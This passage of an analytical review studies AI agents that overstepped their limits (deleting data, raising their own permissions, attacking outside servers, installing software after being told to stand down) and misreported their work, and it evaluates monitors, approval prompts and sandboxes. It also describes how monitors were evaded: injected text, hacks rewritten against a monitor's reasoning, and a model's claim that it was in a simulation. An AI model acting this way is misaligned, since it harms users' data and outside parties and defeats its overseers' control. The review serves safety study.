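Monitors can also fail in more basic ways. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitors missed everything done by subagents, the helpers that an agent launches to do part of its work. Simple text designed to trick a model into ignoring its instructions reliably fooled the monitors, even when they were warned about it.

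Anthropic's tests of its training monitors suggest that feedback is especially useful to an agent trying to avoid detection. The monitors reliably caught about 90% of known reward hacks. When researchers let a model repeatedly rewrite the hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of those tested fell below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this set-up unrealistically adversarial, but the result is still a good reason to show a monitor's detailed explanations only to the staff who review its alerts.

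### What people approve in practice

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because every tester received a clearly dangerous command. Fewer than one in seven refused it, and refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

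In the same experiment, those testers would have added little to an automatic check. Auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands and allowed 116, of which the testers refused only six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every request. Careful reviewers working on their own systems might add more, but they would still face the same repetition.

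Many users have stopped reviewing commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. One in four interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. A company that relies on human approval should check whether its employees still see the requests.

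People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger, such as a plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because they disliked the approach rather than because they noticed a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people read plans, which they receive less often and can judge against what they want.

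Human decisions are most useful when they are infrequent and the person can understand the consequences. A person should decide whether an agent may delete the only copy of some data, publish something under someone's name, or gain access beyond its task. Anthropic describes an agent that needed only to read billing information but tried to take a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Another agent tried to end programs across roughly 2,000 units of computing work and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode blocked both. A person could have judged either action from a one-sentence description of its effect, but might have missed the danger if shown only the technical command.

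When an action affects another person's property or account, as the gym cancellation did, the request for approval also has to go to somebody with authority over it.

InfoQ reports Anthropic's view that containment should depend on how much meaningful oversight a user can provide. A programmer may understand a command that an office worker cannot judge. If the office worker's agent can run that command, it needs a tighter sandbox, because an approval button would make the worker responsible without giving them much control.

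### Who can stop a run?

OpenAI's monitoring detected a port scan on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation it came from, but the agents kept running because on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack. The June alert came much earlier than this page would have, so the page would have helped only if the people who received it had responded differently.

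OpenAI now pages staff at any hour about the most serious alerts, and those staff can end the experiments concerned. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

Under these rules, staff pause a run when they are unsure about an alert. In June, by contrast, the agents kept running while people investigated an ambiguous alert. Pausing usually does less harm than letting the agents continue. A half-hour pause would add less than 2% to a run as long as the attack at AISI, provided that testers can resume the run where it stopped. Frequent false alarms would add more delay, and staff might start dismissing them as quickly as Claude Code users approve commands.

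Reviewers need clear rules for dismissing an alert as well as permission to act on one. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training tasks, so models trained on those tasks for longer than they should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks faster than its systems could check them, and people had to decide on each flagged task. The company froze changes for about a month to rebuild the process, and has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

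Stopping agents also requires shutting down everything they are using. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. Ending only the original runs would have left all of these active. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or task.

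Someone also has to decide when the work may resume, and that person needs to know what the responders have found, including signs like OpenAI's message board. OpenAI's new plan will specify who can pause a run, isolate a system and approve a restart.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether such arrangements work. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring, and they recommend that embedded evaluators examine how quickly alerts reach a reviewer and what happened to past alerts. METR's published account of its test at Anthropic does not mention an evaluation of that stage either. A drill would add direct evidence. Testers could have a harmless agent trigger a serious alert at night, without warning the staff on call, and measure how long it takes until the agent can no longer act.

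## Do the same conditions matter when agents are used for ordinary work?

Most users don't ask agents to attack anything, which is a good reason to expect less trouble from ordinary work. Tidying a spreadsheet, for example, involves neither AISI's unusual configurations nor the persistence that Anthropic says cyber evaluations reward. The user normally runs such a task once, with the provider's misuse classifiers on.

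These differences make attacks on strangers' servers less likely, but they are a much weaker reason to expect agents to keep to their instructions. The gym agent and the OpenAI model that published contest results on GitHub were both doing harmless work when they overstepped. Anthropic's point that thousands of runs bring out rare lapses is also a reason to expect lapses in ordinary work, since people almost certainly run agents on everyday tasks far more often than any laboratory runs an evaluation.

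### An agent that took "continue" as permission

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six agents for its daily work. The main agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run any command its user account permitted. A second agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The main agent's guidelines told it to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". They contained no rule about installing software.

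On the day of the incident, the laboratory head asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it, and the head agreed to wait. The oversight agent then messaged the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread praising the same tool and asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent replied that the laboratory's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head answered "continué", which in the laboratory's usual mix of Spanish and English meant "keep talking". The agent said it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn.

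| Time after the thread arrived | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | The agent tries to install the tool's add-ons but stops at a confirmation prompt |
| 4 minutes | It repeats the command with an option that skips the prompt, adding 107 components and overwriting the register of the laboratory's own 17 |
| 7 minutes | It installs a program for the whole machine |
| 10 minutes | It tries an administrator command, which the operating system refuses |
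| 12 minutes | The head of the laboratory notices and tells it to stop, and it does |
| 18 hours | The oversight agent finds the machine-wide program and removes it |
| 3 days | A full review finds the 107 unauthorised directories and the damaged register |

The head intervened nine minutes after the first command, much faster than AISI and OpenAI responded. But the agent had overwritten the register eight minutes before that, and its last command had already failed because its account lacked administrator rights. This limit worked without anyone having to understand what the agent was doing. Cuadros and Maiga think that without it the agent would probably have gone on to set up access to email, calendar and cloud services.

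The oversight agent had some useful independence because it ran on a different company's model and had not seen the thread. However, it worked only when the head of the laboratory opened a session, and on its first pass it checked installed packages but not the files on disk. Around the same time, the main agent told it that the installation had failed because a component was missing, and asked for a better way to manage such components. The main agent didn't mention that nobody had approved the installation. It didn't describe its conduct as breaking a rule until the head questioned it in detail.

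The agent had explicit instructions not to take this action. In Anthropic's replays, a single sentence from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 every time, but that sentence was recent. The stand-down message was six hours old and conflicted with a general instruction to be resourceful. Its failure resembles the way reminders lost their effect in the Mythos 5 replays. Cuadros and Maiga recommend storing a refusal as a rule that software enforces, because newer material can outweigh a message in the agent's record.

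They use the term "ambient persuasion" for harmless content that comes before an unauthorised action. It is uncertain whether the thread caused this action, because the agent was already inclined to install the tool. The agent had worked with the same access for about two weeks without a comparable incident, but that is too short a period to establish a rate. Cuadros also built and operated the system, so the logs are stronger evidence than the interpretation. The logs leave little doubt that the agent could run unrestricted commands, had conflicting instructions and faced no check before a command ran.

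### What users report online

Users who have a similar experience sometimes post a screenshot of it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such posts on the social network X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The three researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of users or developers.

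The researchers first collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420 that might describe a relevant incident. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, leaving 698 incidents.

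The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7.

An agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Google's coding agent erased an entire drive, including years of photographs, after a user asked it to clear a cache. Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions. An agent that had lost its access to a messaging service took over another agent's account and kept posting.

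The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used open-source charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's proposed code change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Its owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for this behavior. Like the agent in AISI's most serious case, this agent pressured a real maintainer who had refused its code, but publicly and without malware.

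These posts are good evidence that agents overstep in everyday use, with real accounts and data, but weak evidence of how often, because people don't post about uneventful runs and the researchers don't know how many there were. Several companies released more capable agents during those five months. If people used agents five times as much by the end, the count could have risen fivefold without agents behaving any differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many incidents probably never appear on X, partly because employers restrict what staff can share.

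The 698 incidents also include more than unsanctioned actions. The researchers counted cases of either misaligned or covert behaviour, so an agent that falsely claimed to have saved a file is included even though it did nothing outside its task. They also counted an agent that a stranger manipulated into sending about $270,000 in cryptocurrency, which is closer to hijacking. Some of the worst losses may have happened because agents misunderstood their instructions. If so, they call for clearer commands and backups more than for a monitor that looks for deception.

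If the scoring model had wrongly accepted two of every 1,000 screened posts, those errors would account for about 370 of the 895 positive results. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the model against two human reviewers and found that it agreed with the reviewers' combined scores slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the check covered only 52 posts, far too few to measure such a small error rate. About three quarters of the incidents received a 5, the lowest score that counted.

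Scoring errors explain the increase less well. If the error rate had stayed constant, false reports would have grown only about 1.7 times, in line with the number of screened posts. So unless the model's accuracy changed, real incidents, or better-documented posts about them, must have increased faster than that.

OpenAI responded that its coding agent, Codex, is designed to pause before higher-risk actions, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Engaging In Deceptive And Scheming Behaviour* (2026), relaying a Guardian report. One post in the study shows Codex recognising in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raising its own permissions and writing a file. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, because OpenAI may not consider writing one file a higher-risk action. But a user who chooses read-only mode expects the agent not to write anything.

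### Testing agents with both routes open

A benchmark's designers know how many tasks each agent attempted, so they can calculate a rate. Zhang and colleagues measured the rate of roughly one in five on such a benchmark. Most of its tasks resemble ordinary work, ranging from travel bookings and shopping to health records and school administration.

Each task can be completed by permitted means, but a forbidden action is also possible. The researchers had a model test both routes to confirm that they worked. The agents therefore never needed the forbidden action to finish, unlike the agents in Anthropic's impossible hacking task. They could also ask questions of a simulated user, played by another model, which refused anything outside the assignment but never warned them unprompted. All the services were imitations, so no real account was at risk.

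Zhang and colleagues put agents under 14 kinds of pressure, 12 of them ordinary. For example, a user might leave unclear how many files to delete, or an expired instruction might remain in the agent's memory. The permitted procedure might take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a colleague with no authority might argue that the action was reasonable. In the two malicious kinds, a planted text contained either an order to take the forbidden action or forged permission for it.

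| Model | Overstepped, all tasks | Overstepped, malicious pressure | Overstepped, ordinary pressure | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 11.7% | 18.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 16.5% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 30.0% |

The two pressure columns cover only the 87 matched pairs of tasks, so they don't average to the overall rates. Because the researchers grouped the 12 ordinary pressures together, their results don't show which ones users should worry about most.

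The software around a model, called the harness, also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, so users can't assume that a model will keep to its task better if it thinks for longer.

Some agents overstepped without completing the task. In one case, a user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file, and then ran out of steps. The agents in the security tests also tended to widen their search when they couldn't find what they needed, but with far more serious results.

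Agents behaved fairly consistently when they repeated a task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. In 24% of cases, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three attempts. If each attempt had carried an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. Overstepping therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular agent and task, so testing an agent on harmless copies of one's own work should be more informative than an average rate.

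Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for model, harness, effort and type of work. Agents may ask more often in situations where they would have behaved well anyway, so the difference may not mean that asking prevents overstepping. Unlike real users, the simulated user also answered consistently and never tired of questions.

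The timing of a question matters too. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent made no contact until after its first forbidden action, when the user could object but not prevent it.

The benchmark may miss problems that take longer to develop. Each run had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns, while the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 hours or more. People increasingly give agents long assignments at work, and neither this benchmark nor the posts on X can show how the risk changes over a full day.

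### Openings in commercial systems

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left forbidden actions possible, and some commercial products do so by accident. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two such products that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. One product was an assistant that diagnosed faults in GitHub projects, and the other was a platform where customers could build their own agents.

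Both products let agents run code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and open outbound connections. The assistant's container could also reach storage holding copies of customers' projects. On the platform, files from one session remained available in later ones, so one customer might have seen another's data. OpenAI's package server had similar weaknesses, but these products were built to handle customers' work.

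The testers acted as attackers, so their results don't show how often an agent would misuse these openings on its own. But an agent that has only misunderstood a request could use the same openings.

The developers had relied on protections better suited to older software. Their cloud monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, so it didn't flag an agent's actions, which came from a trusted internal service. The products also didn't always record the agent's reasoning and actions, so an incident would have been hard to investigate.

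The team behind the GitHub assistant treated a user who tagged a problem for the agent as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That view of consent is far too broad, because a user who wants a fault diagnosed has not agreed to let the agent read other projects, and may not see all the text that the agent will act on.

Eykholt and colleagues found related problems in their February 2026 review of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps. It typically runs with all of its user's privileges, and its main session is outside the sandbox by default, so it can change its own settings. The project offers containers and lists of approved tools and contacts. But rules at several levels can override one another in complicated ways, and a user can easily allow something they meant to block.

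The two products and the open-source project all gave agents broad access and relied partly on users to understand the consequences. Three systems are too few to represent the whole market, and IBM's team reported the weaknesses so that the developers could fix them.

### What changes outside a test

| Condition | Security tests in 2026 | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Off in most of the incidents | Usually on, but aimed at attacks |
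| Task | Breaking into systems, sometimes with no permitted solution | Mostly harmless, though files or permissions may be missing |
| Scope | Often unstated or inaccurate | Often a sentence or two |
| Credentials | Real ones found or stolen along the way | The user's own, available from the start |
| Data | Mostly invented, until an agent left the exercise | Real, and sometimes the only copy |
| Outside connections | Open by choice or by mistake | Often open because the work needs them |
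| Supervision | Staff and logs, but often no live monitor | Often one person, or nobody during a run |

The classifiers are the clearest advantage of ordinary use, but they do little to prevent the deletions that users report online. The main agent in Cincinnati installed a tool through ordinary software channels, and a classifier for cyberattacks would not be expected to block that. An action classifier such as Claude Code's auto mode suits such cases better.

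Ordinary use is riskier in one respect, because an agent that manages someone's accounts already has the passwords. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to find working ones. In one of the incidents on X, a user asked an agent to create a demonstration account for an app. The agent used stored credentials to write a paid subscription directly into the live database, although nobody had asked it to upgrade the account.

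Supervision is probably weaker in ordinary work too. The Cincinnati laboratory had an unusually attentive user and a second agent for oversight, and still took three days to find all the damage. An agent left running overnight on a home computer may have neither. If nothing visibly breaks, the user may never discover that the agent read a private file or changed a setting.

People outside the conversation are even less likely to notice, so they depend on someone telling them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government was notified only after a delay. A system's owner can't check the records or close the route an agent used until they learn that something happened.

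### What users can do themselves

Users can decide what an agent can reach, even though they can't retrain its model. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. For a personal assistant, this could mean a separate account that can draft emails but not send or delete them. For a coding agent, it could mean a sandbox that holds a copy of one project and no passwords for live systems, and that connects only to the services the project needs. Anyone who gives an agent important files should keep a backup that the agent can't change.

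Eykholt and colleagues doubt that ordinary developers and users can set all this up correctly, and call for ready-made sandboxes that are easy to switch on. Until these are common, safe default settings matter more than long lists of options. A company can configure the accounts and sandboxes centrally instead of leaving that to each employee.

Written instructions are still worth giving. A user should name the files or accounts that the agent may change and tell it to ask before going beyond them. For a step that would be hard to undo, the user should approve the specific action and target, so that the agent can't treat a casual "continue" as consent. Approval requests should be rare enough that the user still reads them. If the user has already refused something, removing the permission is safer than relying on the agent to remember the refusal.

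Users also need a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. The Cincinnati agent obeyed when the laboratory's head told it to stop, but the agent deleting emails reportedly did not. Revoking an agent's login or shutting down its machine doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Users are better off learning how to do this before they give an agent access to anything important, especially if it runs on a company's servers and will keep working after they close their laptop.

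After an incident, the user should compare files, settings and installed programs with their earlier state rather than rely on the agent's account. In Cincinnati, the agent described a failed installation, but comparing the folders would have revealed 107 new ones.

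## How do the safeguards work together, and which would have stopped the known incidents?

Every safeguard misses some unsanctioned actions, so organisations that run agents usually combine several. This helps most when the safeguards fail for different reasons. Anthropic has tested four of its safeguards on recordings of its own incidents, with some successes and one worrying failure.

### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

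Anthropic tested the safeguards on the three incidents it disclosed in July. It discovered the January incident too late to study it in the same depth.

Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode, the action classifier in Claude Code, would have blocked two. New offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught two of the incidents but missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Mythos 5 had argued in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

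Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of these incidents, so the model probably wasn't writing to influence the monitor. A model that was trying to mislead the monitor would presumably be at least as persuasive. Anthropic is now trying to make its offline monitors harder to persuade.

The good results should be discounted for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own safeguards, and it built the live monitors after July, when it already knew what the incidents looked like. A recording also can't show how the model would have responded to a block, and in replays Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode's blocks. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate. The 95% Wilson interval is 44% to 100% for three successes out of three, and 21% to 94% for two out of three. Even those intervals assume that the incidents were a random sample of similar cases.

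Fable 5's classifiers would have ended all three runs, but they also flagged many of the permitted attacks. A classifier that blocked every hacking exercise would have ended all three runs too, so the test doesn't show that Fable 5's classifiers can distinguish a stranger's server from a practice target.

### What would have stopped each incident?

The evidence for the other incidents is more mixed. Some comes from replays, some from the companies' claims, and some from the fact that an agent can't attack a system it can't reach.

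| Incident | No route to the internet | Misuse classifier or live monitor | Clear written limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three main cases | Yes | Yes, on recordings | Often, in replays |
| AISI, attack on a GitHub project | Yes | Probably, according to Anthropic | Usually, in replays |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | Yes, but only without the package service | Probably, according to OpenAI | Probably, in early tests that also restored the product's harness |
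| Google and Meta, tests at Irregular | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Cincinnati, unapproved installation | Yes, but the laboratory's daily work needed a connection | A misuse classifier probably would not have | No, the agent had already received one |

A closed network would have stopped every incident in the table, but only if it had no indirect routes out, such as OpenAI's package server. The Cincinnati laboratory could hardly have worked offline, so it had to rely on other limits, such as its agent's lack of administrator rights.

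The written limits are promising because they take almost no effort to add. But Mythos 5 occasionally ignored an explicit prohibition in AISI's replays, and even occasional failures are too many if the next step could put malware on strangers' computers. Written limits can reduce how often the other safeguards are needed, but they can't replace them.

### Matching safeguards to conditions

The table below lists the conditions behind the incidents and the safeguards that address them. "Tested" means someone measured the safeguard's effect in an experiment, a replay or a recording. "Adopted" means an organisation introduced the safeguard, or announced that it would, after an incident. "Argued" means the case for the safeguard rests mainly on reasoning.

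| Condition | Safeguard | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers off | Leave them on | Tested | Anthropic's recordings, though the classifiers also flag permitted attacks |
| Open internet access | No connection by default, with rules enforced outside the agent's machine | Adopted | Changes at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI |
| Nobody watching live | A monitor that can block an action or end the run | Tested and adopted | Anthropic's recordings, and new live monitoring at all three organisations |
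| No permitted solution | A way to give up without penalty | Tested | Replays of Anthropic's research model |
| No permitted solution | A check beforehand that the task can be solved | Adopted | Changes at Anthropic and AISI |
| Unstated scope | Written limits | Tested and adopted | Replays by Anthropic and AISI, and Anthropic's rules for testing partners |
| Services shared between runs | A separate or fixed copy for each run | Argued | OpenAI removed its package server, but nobody compared the alternatives |
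| Credentials that open too much | A narrow credential for each run | Argued | Hugging Face's systems refused some requests from an agent with a narrow credential |
| Very long runs | Limits on time and computing, or approval for large budgets | Argued | Agents with larger budgets joined OpenAI's message board more often |
| Alerts that staff dismiss | A pause unless staff can show that the alert is false | Adopted | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
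| Broad permissions in everyday work | An action classifier | Tested | Auto mode missed 17% of real cases at Anthropic and 81% of actions in a harder independent test |

Researchers have mostly tested the safeguards that are easy to test. They can add a sentence to a recorded run and restart the model hundreds of times, or run a new classifier over an old transcript. To test separate package servers, they would have to rebuild the infrastructure and run many agents on it at once. As a result, they have the least evidence about shared services, credentials and budgets, all of which mattered in the attack on Hugging Face.

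Wide adoption isn't evidence that a safeguard works, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all under pressure to show they had responded and could reasonably act before an experiment was possible. This lack of evidence hardly matters for network isolation, but the value of a solvability check is less certain, since some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

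### When two layers fail together

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action only 1% of the time. If the mistakes are related, the chance is higher. For two safeguards with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their mistakes,

chance that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. An agent that keeps trying makes the difference much more serious:

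| | Unrelated mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second safeguard misses an action that the first has missed | 10% | 55% |
| Both miss a single attempt | 1% | 5.5% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | about 10% | about 43% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the last row assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. Anthropic's three incidents are too few to measure how correlated safeguard failures are, but one case shows how a correlation can arise. Mythos 5's alignment and the monitoring of its reasoning were supposed to be separate layers, but both failed because of the same bad argument. The model concluded that it was in a simulation, which weakened its restraint, and the same argument then persuaded the monitor.

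According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident and warns that flawed reasoning can make harmful actions look benign, which undermines any safeguard that relies on monitoring what a model writes.

A second safeguard should therefore rely on different evidence from the first, even if it is less accurate. In the example above, two correlated monitors let through 5.5% of dangerous actions. Replacing one of them with a barrier that misses 30% of dangerous actions, but whose misses are unrelated to the remaining monitor's, would reduce the figure to 3%. A mediocre network rule might therefore protect outsiders better than a second good monitor that reads the same reasoning as the first.

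Layers can also fail together when they depend on the same component. OpenAI's agents used the same package server to exchange messages and, later, to reach the internet, so weaknesses in that server undermined both the separation between runs and the network controls. Raftari warns that several controls offer little extra protection if they all depend on one service or credential.

Within a single layer, by contrast, every part usually has to work. A live alert prevents harm only if the monitor detects the problem, the alert reaches someone, and that person stops the run. If each of these three parts independently works 90% of the time, the layer works about 73% of the time. OpenAI's response to the port scan on 27 June failed at the last step.

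Raftari proposes scoring six parts of a setup from 0 to 1, including its network, monitoring and response, and either taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores together. Multiplication suits parts that must all work, such as the three steps of an alert, but it is misleading for barriers that back one another up. Adding a barrier that scores 0.9 would lower the total by a tenth, even though the system would be safer. Taking the lowest score partly avoids this problem but gives no credit for a backup.

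### How AISI rebuilt its tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July attacks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has made the three changes it promised to make before resuming them. It has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs its evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, supported the work.

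Each change addresses a condition present in July. The agents could contact almost anyone on the internet, so tighter controls reduce the number of people they could harm. AISI found out about the attack only because the agent used Tor, and monitoring designed for the evaluation should depend less on luck. Better test design should catch faulty prompts and unstated limits, which may have given agents a reason to look elsewhere.

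The safeguards can also partly make up for one another's failures. If a flaw in the task leads an agent to look for another way in, the network controls may still keep it from reaching outsiders. If the testers have approved a service that lets agents contact strangers, the monitor may detect the first message. The monitor is a better backup if it checks destinations and actions as well as the agent's reasoning, because Mythos 5's reasoning was wrong about which people were real.

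None of the three changes restores the providers' misuse classifiers, so a mistake in the network rules would again expose outsiders to a model without those classifiers.

Accounts differ on how far AISI has restricted agents' internet access. Punto Informatico reports that future evaluations will run without it. AISI itself refers to "tighter controls", which could allow exceptions, and it had earlier promised to require a justification each time it granted access. How well the new controls work depends heavily on how many exceptions AISI makes and what the agents can do with them.

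AISI calls these changes the first phase of its work. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations, which suggests some tests remained on hold. On 12 October AISI also published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry on them.

The rebuilding took about nine weeks from the day AISI shut down the runs. AISI had reason to look at its test design sooner. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in an exercise is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it showed that models were looking for solutions the designers had not intended.

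### A rule for every action

Raftari's paper sets out five layers of safeguards, the Boundary Assurance Stack. The first layer is a signed list of permitted targets and actions that software can enforce, and a way for the agent to stop or ask for review. The second gives the agent only the tools, credentials and computing power its task requires. The third keeps the network controls, logs and off switch where the agent can't reach them. The fourth monitors the agent's actions and their effects. The fifth requires staff to stop related runs under conditions agreed in advance, tell anyone affected, and restart only after fixing the cause.

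Before each action *a*, software would apply the rule

Allow(*a*) = [*a* is permitted] × [its target is on the approved list] × [risk(*a*) < *τ*] × [the authorisation is still valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so a single false statement blocks the action. *τ* is the highest risk the testers will accept.

In the PyPI incident, this rule would have stopped Mythos 5 when it tried to register with an outside email provider, because the provider would not have been on the list. The model's belief that it was in a simulation would have made no difference. The model's argument could have influenced only the risk score, and only if the software that calculated the score read the model's reasoning.

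The rule depends on an accurate list. Irregular believed that nobody owned the name of its fictional company, but the name matched a real website. If the testers had put that name on the approved list, the software could have authorised an attack on the real site. A list of internal addresses would have been safer, provided somebody had checked where they led.

Raftari also suggests tracking six warning signs during a run: repeated failure, probing of boundaries, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, changes in privileges and gaps in the logs. The system would pause a run if its estimated risk passed one threshold, and end it and any related runs if the risk passed a higher one. By 27 June, agents at OpenAI had probed the network, reached the internet, exchanged messages and made themselves administrators. Different people knew about different signs, so a system that combined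 them could have made the danger much clearer.

Raftari gives no values for the thresholds or the weight of each sign, and presents the scheme as something to test. He says he would revise or reject the relevant parts if agents routinely got around the lists, if having a way to quit made capability tests useless, or if the monitors raised too many false alarms. Evidence that ordinary controls worked equally well at a lower cost would count against the scheme's added complexity.

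### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which set out why it should be safe to go ahead. AISI uses the term for a reasoned argument that a system is safe in the specific setting where people train or use it. A safety case improves on a checklist because somebody has to explain why the safeguards are sufficient together. With a checklist, somebody could have approved OpenAI's container, package server and shared credential one at a time.

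OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release to customers. The model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. During training, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important.

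OpenAI now believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet. To test these barriers, teams of its strongest models continuously try to get online, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests target the failures of July, when agents reached the internet and organised themselves across separate runs.

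The tests can't prove that no route exists, because a model still in training may become better at finding one than the models that tested the system. In the later stages, when a model can use real accounts and the internet, OpenAI has to depend more on the model's alignment, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may fail on the same occasions that alignment does.

A safety case would have been especially useful on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its cyber tests after replacing the package server. To argue that the restart was safe, staff would have needed evidence that agents could no longer use the server to communicate or get online. Within two days, agents were doing both. But a safety case written without knowledge of the message board could have been as mistaken as the decision to restart.

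OpenAI's own staff write and review these arguments, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions. They have a strong interest in safety, but they also work for an organisation that wants to release its models.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can check whether a company's safeguards match its description of them. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. At AI companies, evaluators would examine the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents' access, and the models' alignment. Charnock and colleagues call for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company could redact sensitive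 information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Giving evaluators access would not by itself have prevented the known incidents. In March, METR found weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, but its work did not cover the tests at Irregular, where all four of Anthropic's incidents took place. At OpenAI, employees had seen the message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but leaders still lacked the information they needed. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that a senior employee be accountable for responding to evaluators' findings and that serious concerns go to the board. This could have helped in June if the evaluators had been looking at the right system.

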